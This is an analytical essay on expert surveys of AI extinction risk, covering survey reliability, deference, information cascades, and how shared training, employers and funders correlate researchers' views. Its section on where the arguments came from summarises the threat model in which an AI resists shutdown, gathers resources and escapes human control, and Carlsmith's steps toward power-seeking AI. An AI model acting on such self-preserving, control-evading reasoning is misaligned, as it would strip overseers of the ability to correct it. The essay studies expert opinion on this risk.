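O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. An open question avoids the objection that the survey suggested the idea to respondents.

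AI Impacts considers this survey weaker than its own because the response rate was 4%, outsiders can't check how the survey team chose whom to invite, and the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The last criticism could also be made of AI Impacts' own 2024 round, in which it dropped 472 of 2,052 replies, or 23%, although it did so because it had invited those people by mistake.

The two results are consistent, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something they consider almost certain. The 2024 respondents followed the same pattern. When Grace's team asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. An open question measures what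 comes to mind first and a direct question measures what people say when someone raises the subject, but neither measures how much thought people have given to their answers.

Researchers who agree that the risk is substantial often disagree about what to do. In the 2024 round, 34% of respondents said that a slower pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred a faster pace and 29% the current one. Since 51% put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more, at least one respondent in six did so without preferring a slower pace. More safety research was much more popular, with 72% in favour, up from the 47% who wanted to give AI safety more priority in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% support in a separate survey, but it defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher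 can want without believing that AI might kill anyone.

The surveys also suggest that the concern doesn't come from general pessimism. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and AI Impacts reports that nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. This optimism makes it only somewhat less likely that researchers would voice the same concern about any powerful technology, since a person can be enthusiastic about a technology and still worry about it by habit.

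Larger numbers often describe milder outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 international experts judged that, without new measures, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's definition of catastrophe includes any harm that costs more than $100 billion, as a severe hurricane can, or kills more than a million people. Almost all of humanity would survive most of these events, so the figures can't confirm the 10% median for an extinction-level outcome.

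This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The method helps people correct careless mistakes but makes their answers less independent. By the third round, an expert's estimate partly reflects what the other 271 said.

The most recent survey is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents and resignations. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it wasn't plausible at all. Almost half still expected AI to have a good effect in the long run. The margin of error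 on the 30% is about nine points even if the respondents are a random sample of authors, which is doubtful. Respondents may also have taken "a major risk to humanity" to mean something well short of extinction.

### AI-safety leaders and the wider field

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes give higher estimates than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from the AI-safety and existential-risk communities answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave a median of 10%, but their main question had no time limit, so the gap between the groups is probably larger than the difference between the medians.

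AI safety researchers may know more about the risk than other researchers, having studied it for years. But people also go into AI safety because they are worried, and someone with a very low estimate of the risk is unlikely to build a career on it or travel to a summit about it. Knowledge and selection would both raise the median estimate, so we can't tell from the median alone which matters more.

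Two other results suggest that selection accounts for much of the gap. In Grace's 2023 data, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, so thinking about it doesn't seem to raise estimates much. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk, few of whom can have been specialists, gave a median of about 50%, twice that of the safety leaders. The most direct test would be to ask a large group of safety researchers what they believed before they entered the field, but nobody has done this.

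Interviews with AI company staff have the same difficulty. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade says it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviewees' estimates show what some insiders think, but they can't fill the gap that the companies' staff left in the 2024 survey.

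### What the spread says about competence

Individual answers varied widely around the average. Kauk's reanalysis covers the 1,321 researchers who answered the main question in 2023. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was 23 points. If the evidence supports one particular probability, then whatever that probability is, a respondent's typical error (root-mean-square) is at least 23 points, which is larger than the average estimate. AI Impacts also concludes that the experts must each be fairly inaccurate, but adds that this is not evidence about the accuracy of their combined judgment.

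Some of the spread may come from the question's wording. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and someone who includes a world in which people live comfortably under the control of machines will give a higher figure than someone who thinks only of extinction. AI Impacts doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between extinction and other outcomes, but it suspects that extinction got a small share. It is therefore wrong to quote the median as a 10% chance that everyone will die.

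Answers can agree more closely without being more informative. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models, and their answers had a median of 10% and a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments. The researchers' wide disagreement at least shows that most of them weren't repeating one published figure.

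Turning the survey into a yes-or-no question gives a better idea of the respondents' competence. In 2024, 51% accepted the claim that the risk is at least 10% and 49% rejected it, so about half of them were wrong. Such a split would almost never occur among 1,489 independent judges with competence 0.6, because the share who were right would nearly always be between 57% and 63%. Applying the first section's rule, by which only the margin counts, would still draw an absurd amount of confidence from this nearly even split. A majority of about 30 people would multiply the odds by 1.5 thirty times, a factor of almost 200,000.

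The urn model, with its error correlation of 0.1, gives a more believable result. If judges are equally good with true and false claims, a 51% share multiplies the odds that the risk is at least 10% by about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. Only 26% of respondents accepted that the risk is at least 25%, and in the same model that share divides the odds of the claim by about 6.6. A reader who trusts the survey enough to worry more about a small risk should therefore also become more doubtful of the figures that safety leaders give.

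A survey could provide stronger evidence for the more modest claim that the risk is too large to ignore. For this purpose, the share of respondents who answered 0% or a tiny fraction of a percent is much more useful than the median, because those respondents reject the claim. In 2023 at least one in twenty gave an answer that rounds to zero, and AI Impacts suspects that many who answered 1% also meant something much smaller.

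## Shared arguments and borrowed opinions

A signature or a survey answer doesn't show how an expert formed an opinion. An expert who identified the danger independently provides more evidence than one who picked up the idea from colleagues. Many others read somebody else's argument, thought about it and agreed. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they would have noticed if the argument was wrong.

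### Where the arguments came from

Most concern about extinction rests on one short argument. Someone builds a machine much more capable than people, with goals that differ from those its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing its goals. The machine therefore resists control, and because it is more capable than we are, it succeeds.

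A handful of writers developed this argument, and they read one another. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky made his own case for treating advanced AI as a danger to humanity, in a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom built on Omohundro's work in 2012 and called the idea "instrumental convergence". His 2014 book on superintelligence brought it to a much wider audience. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, discussed Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments in a 2019 book.

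In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
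| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His list makes the argument easier to check, because a critic can point to the step that seems wrong. But everyone who uses the list also shares any error in it. If he left out a step with a one-in-five chance of happening, every estimate built on the list is five times what it should be, however carefully each reader chose the other numbers.

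The worry has other roots too. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want, and Russell often quotes him. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his mind after concluding, partly from his own work on neural networks, that digital systems might learn better than brains do. But he expects such systems to seek control for the reason Omohundro gave. His opinion is therefore only partly new evidence, since the reader may already have counted Omohundro's argument.

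### Who knows the arguments

If most concerned researchers had taken their views from these writers, they should at least recognise the main ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew several ideas. For instrumental convergence, 63% said they had never heard of it or knew only the name. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and Field's abstract wrongly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it.

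People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, or knew only the name, although it describes the usual way of training a machine-learning model. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. At least one respondent in seven must therefore have accepted the central claim of instrumental convergence without knowing much about the theory. They may have thought of it themselves or absorbed it from films, news reports or colleagues, and the survey doesn't show which.

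Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other camp sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects it to try to preserve itself, and wants researchers to worry about catastrophes. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always switch AI off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

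Anyone who knows which camp a respondent belongs to can guess several of their other opinions, so the respondent's agreement with each one isn't a separate piece of evidence. But the division is less sharp than "two camps" suggests. Field's diagram links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

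People who knew the safety literature better were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and a small group could have produced most of it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average scores on the belief questions are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. On average, they rated the claim that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57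 for people in industry. Suppose they also averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged 1.2. With a typical spread of answers, the gap between the groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's view.

Concern could also lead to familiarity, since worried people read more about what worries them. Field tested whether familiarity raises concern by randomly giving participants one of four short texts: an excerpt from Russell, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each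 text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. Reading a few pages may also affect people less than reading a book.

### Deferring to others

Researchers who have read the arguments may still rely on other people's judgment for numerical estimates. In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites whose users often debate AI risk, named the people they deferred to about when advanced AI would arrive. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting its arrival. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions.

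The respondents were volunteers, and the survey covered when advanced AI would arrive, not the risk of extinction. But people who expect advanced AI soon tend to think it more dangerous, so if Cotra's date was ten years too early, many risk estimates on these websites were probably too high for the same reason.

The number who named themselves may be too high, because having your own view sounds better than borrowing one. One respondent wrote afterwards that what he had called his own view came partly from the people around him. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a reader argued that someone who hears technical reasons for a forecast may think the reasons changed his mind, when he has only used them as an excuse to defer. Sam Clarke replied that he had done this many times. If people can't tell whether they are deferring, surveys that ask them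 will tend to understate deference.

### How a cascade starts

Deference can make a large group unreliable even if nobody in it is careless. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding one after another whether to do something, such as adopt a new product. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people decided, but not their evidence. Eventually someone finds it sensible to ignore their own evidence and follow the others, and everyone afterward does the same, which is called an informational cascade.

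Suppose judges announce in turn whether they think AI risk is serious. The two answers are equally likely at the start, and each judge's private evidence points to the correct answer 70% of the time.

1. Ann has only her own evidence, so she says what it suggests. Suppose she says "serious".
2. Ben can tell what Ann's evidence was. If his points the same way, he also says "serious". If it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. He therefore says "serious" 85% of the time if the risk is serious and 65% of the time if it isn't.
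3. If both say "serious", Carla calculates the odds as 7/3 × 0.85/0.65, or about 3 to 1. Contrary evidence of her own would multiply them by 3/7, which still leaves 1.3 to 1 in favour. She says "serious" whatever her evidence shows.
4. Dan knows that Carla would have said this anyway, so he learns nothing from her. He is in her position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Carla begins again as Ann did.

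If each judge's private evidence is right 70% of the time, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 59.5% chance that a correct cascade has begun after two judges, a 19.5% chance that a wrong one has, and a 21% chance that neither has. After ten judges, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%. So the group eventually settles on the right answer about 75% of the time (0.595/0.79), compared with 70% for one judge alone and 78% for a majority of three independent judges. If the private evidence is right only 60% of the time, the group settles on the right answer about 63% of the time.

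If a thousand judges have all joined a cascade toward "serious", their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3, equivalent to 1.3 independent judges by the earlier method of adding logarithms. A reader whose prior is 10% should move to about 25%, the same confidence they would have after hearing only Ann and Ben.

The loss comes from seeing other people's conclusions but not their evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members can also see each other's evidence. In that group, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change everyone's behaviour, because even people who follow the majority add to the evidence everyone can see. A researcher who publishes reasons, including reasons for doubt, therefore helps others more than one who publishes only a p(doom).

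Cascades also break easily because they rest on so little information. If someone publishes contrary evidence that is as reliable as one judge's private evidence, the odds fall from 3:1 to 1.3:1. The next judge whose own evidence is also contrary will then go against the crowd, even if a thousand people have joined it.

Opinion about AI risk across the whole field doesn't look like a single cascade. In the cascade model everyone ends up agreeing, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk run from 0% to 100%, and prominent dissenters have held their positions for years. Researchers also don't form their opinions one after another, as the model assumes. The model fits better within small communities whose members know one another's estimates, such as the forum users who deferred to Cotra.

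### What a follower's agreement adds

Philosophers disagree about whether a follower's opinion is ever worth counting. Goldman argues against models in which every reliable person adds weight to a side. He argues that a follower who would agree with the leader whether or not the leader was right adds nothing, even though the follower is right as often as the leader. Goldman calls such people non-discriminating reflectors, and his examples are a guru's devotees, the followers of a small elite, and people who pass on a rumour. Since some groups contain more of these people than others, he concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent.

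Coady holds that dependent opinions sometimes add evidence, and he considers Goldman's formal argument against this unsound and the examples unconvincing. He does see some truth in the idea that dependent opinions add nothing, which he explains with the economics of information cascades, and he gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts hold each view.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. As Barnett presents her argument, we never need a special rule that discounts opinions for being dependent. Lackey considers a case in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad checked the answer, his agreement adds support, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he only checked that Beth is usually reliable, his agreement still adds some support, because it gives us a second favourable assessment of her. If he copied without thinking, his opinion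 is worthless, but Lackey says this is because he formed it irrationally.

Barnett replies with a case in which the size of a majority is misleading even though everyone reasons well. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges from its head movements, a method that is also right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies a method. If the millions say "male" and Dawn says "female", an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. The millions may never have met, but they count as one judge because anyone who heard one of their answers could have predicted the rest.

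Thousands of competent AI researchers might each apply the same argument to the same facts, a danger this case illustrates better than the guru does. As with Dietrich and List's jurors, hearing from more researchers would show what the argument implies, but not whether it is a good guide to the truth.

Someone can also defer to a whole group. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends and adopts the most popular answer. She may be right more often than any of them, but her opinion adds no evidence for a person who has already heard all three. Likewise, a researcher who says 10% because that was the median in a survey adds no evidence for a person who has already seen the survey.

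### An expert who checks the argument

Most of these philosophers, including Goldman, would count it as evidence when a researcher accepts the argument for AI risk after checking it for mistakes. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate Lackey's view with two experts who separately accept a claim after reading the same new book. A novice who hears from both experts has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from just one, because each brought some expertise to the reading. On Goldman's test this holds as long as either expert might have rejected the book had it been wrong.

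In Barnett's example, Beth answers a logic question correctly five times out of six, and Chad, who checks her work, catches half of her mistakes. If Chad never rejects a correct answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, and raises our confidence in Beth's answer from 83% to 91%. If Chad were as accurate as Beth and had reached the same answer independently, our confidence would have risen to 96%.

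Checking an argument about AI is less informative than this, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the argument has a 0.7 probability of being sound if the risk is serious, and is certain to be flawed if it isn't. A reader accepts a sound argument 80% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5)/0.5, or about 1.4, in favor of serious risk. Rejection has a ratio of 0.29/0.5, or 0.58, so it lowers the odds by a larger factor than acceptance raises them.

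If ten such readers assess the argument independently and all accept it, the ratio rises to about 77. But readers with the same background may all miss some flaws. If a quarter of flawed arguments have a flaw like that, and readers accept them as often as sound ones, ten acceptances give a ratio of only 3.0, and adding more readers cannot raise it above 3.1. The calculation also assumes that we hear from everyone who checked. If readers who reject the argument lose interest and move on without saying so, ten acceptances may be only weak evidence that it is sound.

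The dispute between Goldman and his critics matters less here than how often researchers reject this argument when it seems wrong to them. They clearly do sometimes. Field took his list of common objections from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented the standard arguments to AI experts, and many of those objections concern specific steps. Carlsmith asked several people to review his six-step argument, and their estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%, so they weren't simply repeating his figure. However, Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that reading changes many minds. If researchers accept or reject the argument according to whether they already see AI as a tool or as an agent, their acceptance reflects that earlier view and is little evidence that the argument is sound.

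The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we don't know how independent two experts are, we should assume they are independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed because two people in the same field often share an influence, even if neither influenced the other. For AI risk, the history of the argument settles this in Goldman's favour.

### Judges who have read the same text

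Language models are an extreme case, because developers train them on largely overlapping text. Kauk questioned 241 models from 33 developers, asking each one five times at every available setting. The models' median estimate of the risk was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

If we treated these models as independent and unbiased judges, the usual formula would put the true risk between about 9.6% and 10.8%. Their answers don't justify that much precision, because the models may all be reflecting an average of what people have written, as Kauk suggests, adjusted by later training that shapes how they answer.

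The models' answers also largely agreed on how the disaster would happen. The options were malicious people, competition between companies or countries, accidents in organisations, and AI that escapes human control. Kauk shuffled their order each time, and loss of control still came first in 88% of answers. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith describe this scenario. Their ideas appear throughout the public discussion of AI risk, and the models seem to have absorbed the argument along with the number.

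Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for those released from 5 March 2026 onwards, compared with 5.5 for earlier ones. The newer models' estimates weren't significantly higher. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its best estimate, though it widened the range it gave as plausible. If the models were deriving their estimates from evidence, we might expect extra reasoning to change them more.

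It is harder to explain by repetition why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether capable models are beginning to understand what they can do, but doesn't think his data show this. More expensive models may also have learned more from the same writings about AI risk.

Kauk proposes withholding published estimates from the training data to see whether the models' answers change. The closest equivalent test for people would be to find machine-learning researchers who have not encountered the arguments, ask them to look for flaws, and publish how many found one.

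## Shared training, employers and funders

Two researchers who have never read the same argument about AI may still make the same mistake because they had the same teacher, work for the same company, or depend on grants from the same foundation. Such ties can shape what people think, as when a student picks up a supervisor's assumptions. They can also bring together people who already agreed, as when a charity that works to prevent extinction hires people who fear it.

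How much a researcher's worry adds to a count of opinions depends on whether it came from her job. If it did, it partly reflects her employer's view and adds little wherever she expresses it. If she was worried before she took the job, her opinion still counts as a separate judgment in a survey of the whole profession, but the agreement within her office is evidence only of how the office hires.

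### Teachers and fellowships

Supervisors pass on their methods and their sense of which problems are worth working on. If a famous professor is wrong about how neural networks will behave, dozens of former students may be wrong in the same way.

Yet Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about extinction despite their long shared history. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and he and Bengio were later colleagues at Bell Labs. From 2004 all three belonged to a Canadian research programme that kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest. Andrew Barto, who signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, supervised the doctorate of Richard Sutton, with whom he later shared a Turing Award. Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. He and Barto may disagree more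 about whether that would be bad than about whether it will happen.

We shouldn't make too much of these cases. They are well known because the people in them disagree, while students who agree with their supervisors get less attention. Three judges are also too few to tell us much. Suppose shared training dictates a common answer to half of all yes-or-no questions, and on the other half each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right. The three would split two to one on 36% of questions, compared with 72% if training had no effect. On these assumptions, the split between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is only twice as likely without a strong shared influence as with one. Tracing who supervised whom across a whole list of signatories would give better evidence, but no study appears to have done this.

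Safety researchers now also have their own training route. The largest programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety research. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls giving the project its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for some students linked to Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants.

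Trainees often go on to work for organisations that supply mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and others. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an earlier notice, claims that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at listed organisations that include all five named above. These are the programme's own figures, and it has an interest in making them look good.

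Sharing a mentor probably reduces fellows' independence less than what everyone in the programme has in common, such as the reading list or their reasons for applying. Suppose the 446 fellows divide evenly among 100 mentors, and the error correlation is 0.3 between fellows of the same mentor and 0.05 between all others. By the earlier formula for groups, they count as about 18.5 independent judges. Doubling the correlation between fellows of the same mentor lowers this only to 17.7, but doubling the correlation between the others lowers it to 9.7.

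Most fellows at least don't spend years moving from one such programme to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people who listed one of nine late-stage fellowships on LinkedIn, and only 12% of them had done another fellowship beforehand. The analysis used AI tools and quick personal judgments to decide who worked in AI safety, and it presents its results as directional.

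### Employers and co-authors

Colleagues see the same internal results, hear the same rumours and depend on the same company doing well. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems may know things that outsiders don't, but many signatures from colleagues should count as fewer independent judgments. Four companies employed 98% of the people on the launch-day list of "Pacing the Frontier".

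Companies can also select for concern about AI risk when they hire. An advertisement for Anthropic's fellowship in AI safety research is aimed at people who are "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". According to the advertisement, over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. This is a sensible way to staff a safety team, but it means the team will be worried whether or not the risk is real.

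Suppose 1,000 researchers could go into safety work. If the risk is serious, 200 of them are worried, and if it is negligible, 100 are. Safety organisations have 80 jobs and give them all to worried people. Everyone in the field is then worried in both cases, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1. A random sample of the 1,000 would distinguish the cases, because it would contain about twice as many worried people if the risk is serious. So a survey of machine-learning researchers in general can be better evidence than a survey of safety specialists, even if the specialists know more.

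Co-authorship gives some idea of how separate the specialists are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, as they define it, covers problems such as systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control. Ethics research covers harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. They labelled each paper by keywords, labelled authors by their papers, and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics.

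The 83% figure covers fewer people than it seems to. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' are with other ethics authors. All three figures agree exactly if the 83% leaves out every collaboration with an author who has published on both subjects, and such authors make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Among the rest, about half of the collaborations would stay within one field if people chose partners regardless of field, so 83% still shows a real division.

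Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a small number of people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having many co-authors, as in most sciences. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, while the paper's table gives that result for 5% of authors. The evidence for distance between the fields is firmer. Chains of at most five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

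The network does not measure opinions. Someone can write a paper on systems that game their objectives without fearing extinction, and two people may write together because they already agree. The network also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Still, it suggests that a reader who has heard from twenty safety researchers has probably heard from one connected community, and that ethics researchers are a partly separate source of judgment. Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this is mainly an objection to giving extinction priority, and someone could accept it while putting the risk at 5%.

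### Where the money comes from

A funder can lead experts to make the same errors by rewarding one conclusion, since a grantee who comes to doubt the danger risks losing next year's grant. It can also do so by funding research into some questions and not others, even if no one changes their views to please it.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The table uses estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November. The shares are calculated from those estimates.

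| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |

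Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower total of $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field, which would make the organisation's share 69%. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

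The fall in Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is the least certain part of the table. The OpenAI Foundation had said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Economists measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. That number was below two for 2025 and three for 2026.

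Long lists of donors can hide how concentrated funding is. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces a database of grants, counts over 700 funders of AI safety since 2003, but this count doesn't show how much each one gave. Funders also overlap. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a research centre at Georgetown University that Coefficient Giving has supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to depend on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and supplied 46% of the fund's main round.

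Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, has also employed some of the people whose arguments other researchers use. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast many forum users deferred to, and Joe Carlsmith, who divided the case for risk into six steps, both worked there until 2025. Cotra now sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. A reader who counts Cotra's forecast, Carlsmith's report and a Coefficient Giving grantee's opinion as three pieces of evidence may be counting one organisation's view three times.

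Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds much of the measurement in this field. It is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. It also funded *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of why people disagree about the risk. For that study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Open Philanthropy staff and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts, who may therefore have resembled one another more than eleven worried researchers chosen at random would have.

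### Does money change beliefs?

In 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argued in Wired that wealthy supporters of effective altruism were using their money to promote a dangerous idea of AI safety. Critics who share this view doubt that agreement within the safety community reflects the evidence. They are right that the money is concentrated. The funder Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it supplies a "concentrated share" and says that other funders could correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

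But concentrated funding doesn't show that the money caused the beliefs, and the order of events suggests that it didn't cause the original ones. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all published their arguments by 2014, a year before the organisation that became Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety. Money doesn't seem to have changed the wider profession's views either. Between 2016 and 2023 the funder helped to turn a tiny field into one with its own laboratories and training programmes, yet the median answer in Katja Grace's surveys stayed the same. The median was the same even among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and hardly any of them can have been living on safety grants. The 2024 survey had a higher median, but respondents answered it before the large funding increases of 2025 and 2026.

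Grace also denies that her surveys are meant to please their funders. She writes for AI Impacts that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to slant the results. Much of the money pays respondents, which makes the sample less biased. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias back to satisfy a donor. This is a good answer to the charge of slanting, but it doesn't address the subtler worry that a survey about extinction may be easier to fund than one about something else.

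The disagreement study also gives evidence on both sides. A funder that wanted to buy agreement probably wouldn't have paid for a study with as many sceptics as believers, or let the researchers publish the sceptics' far lower estimates. But both groups said they would find it highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would suggest new evidence, though they can't rule out that people defer to their friends.

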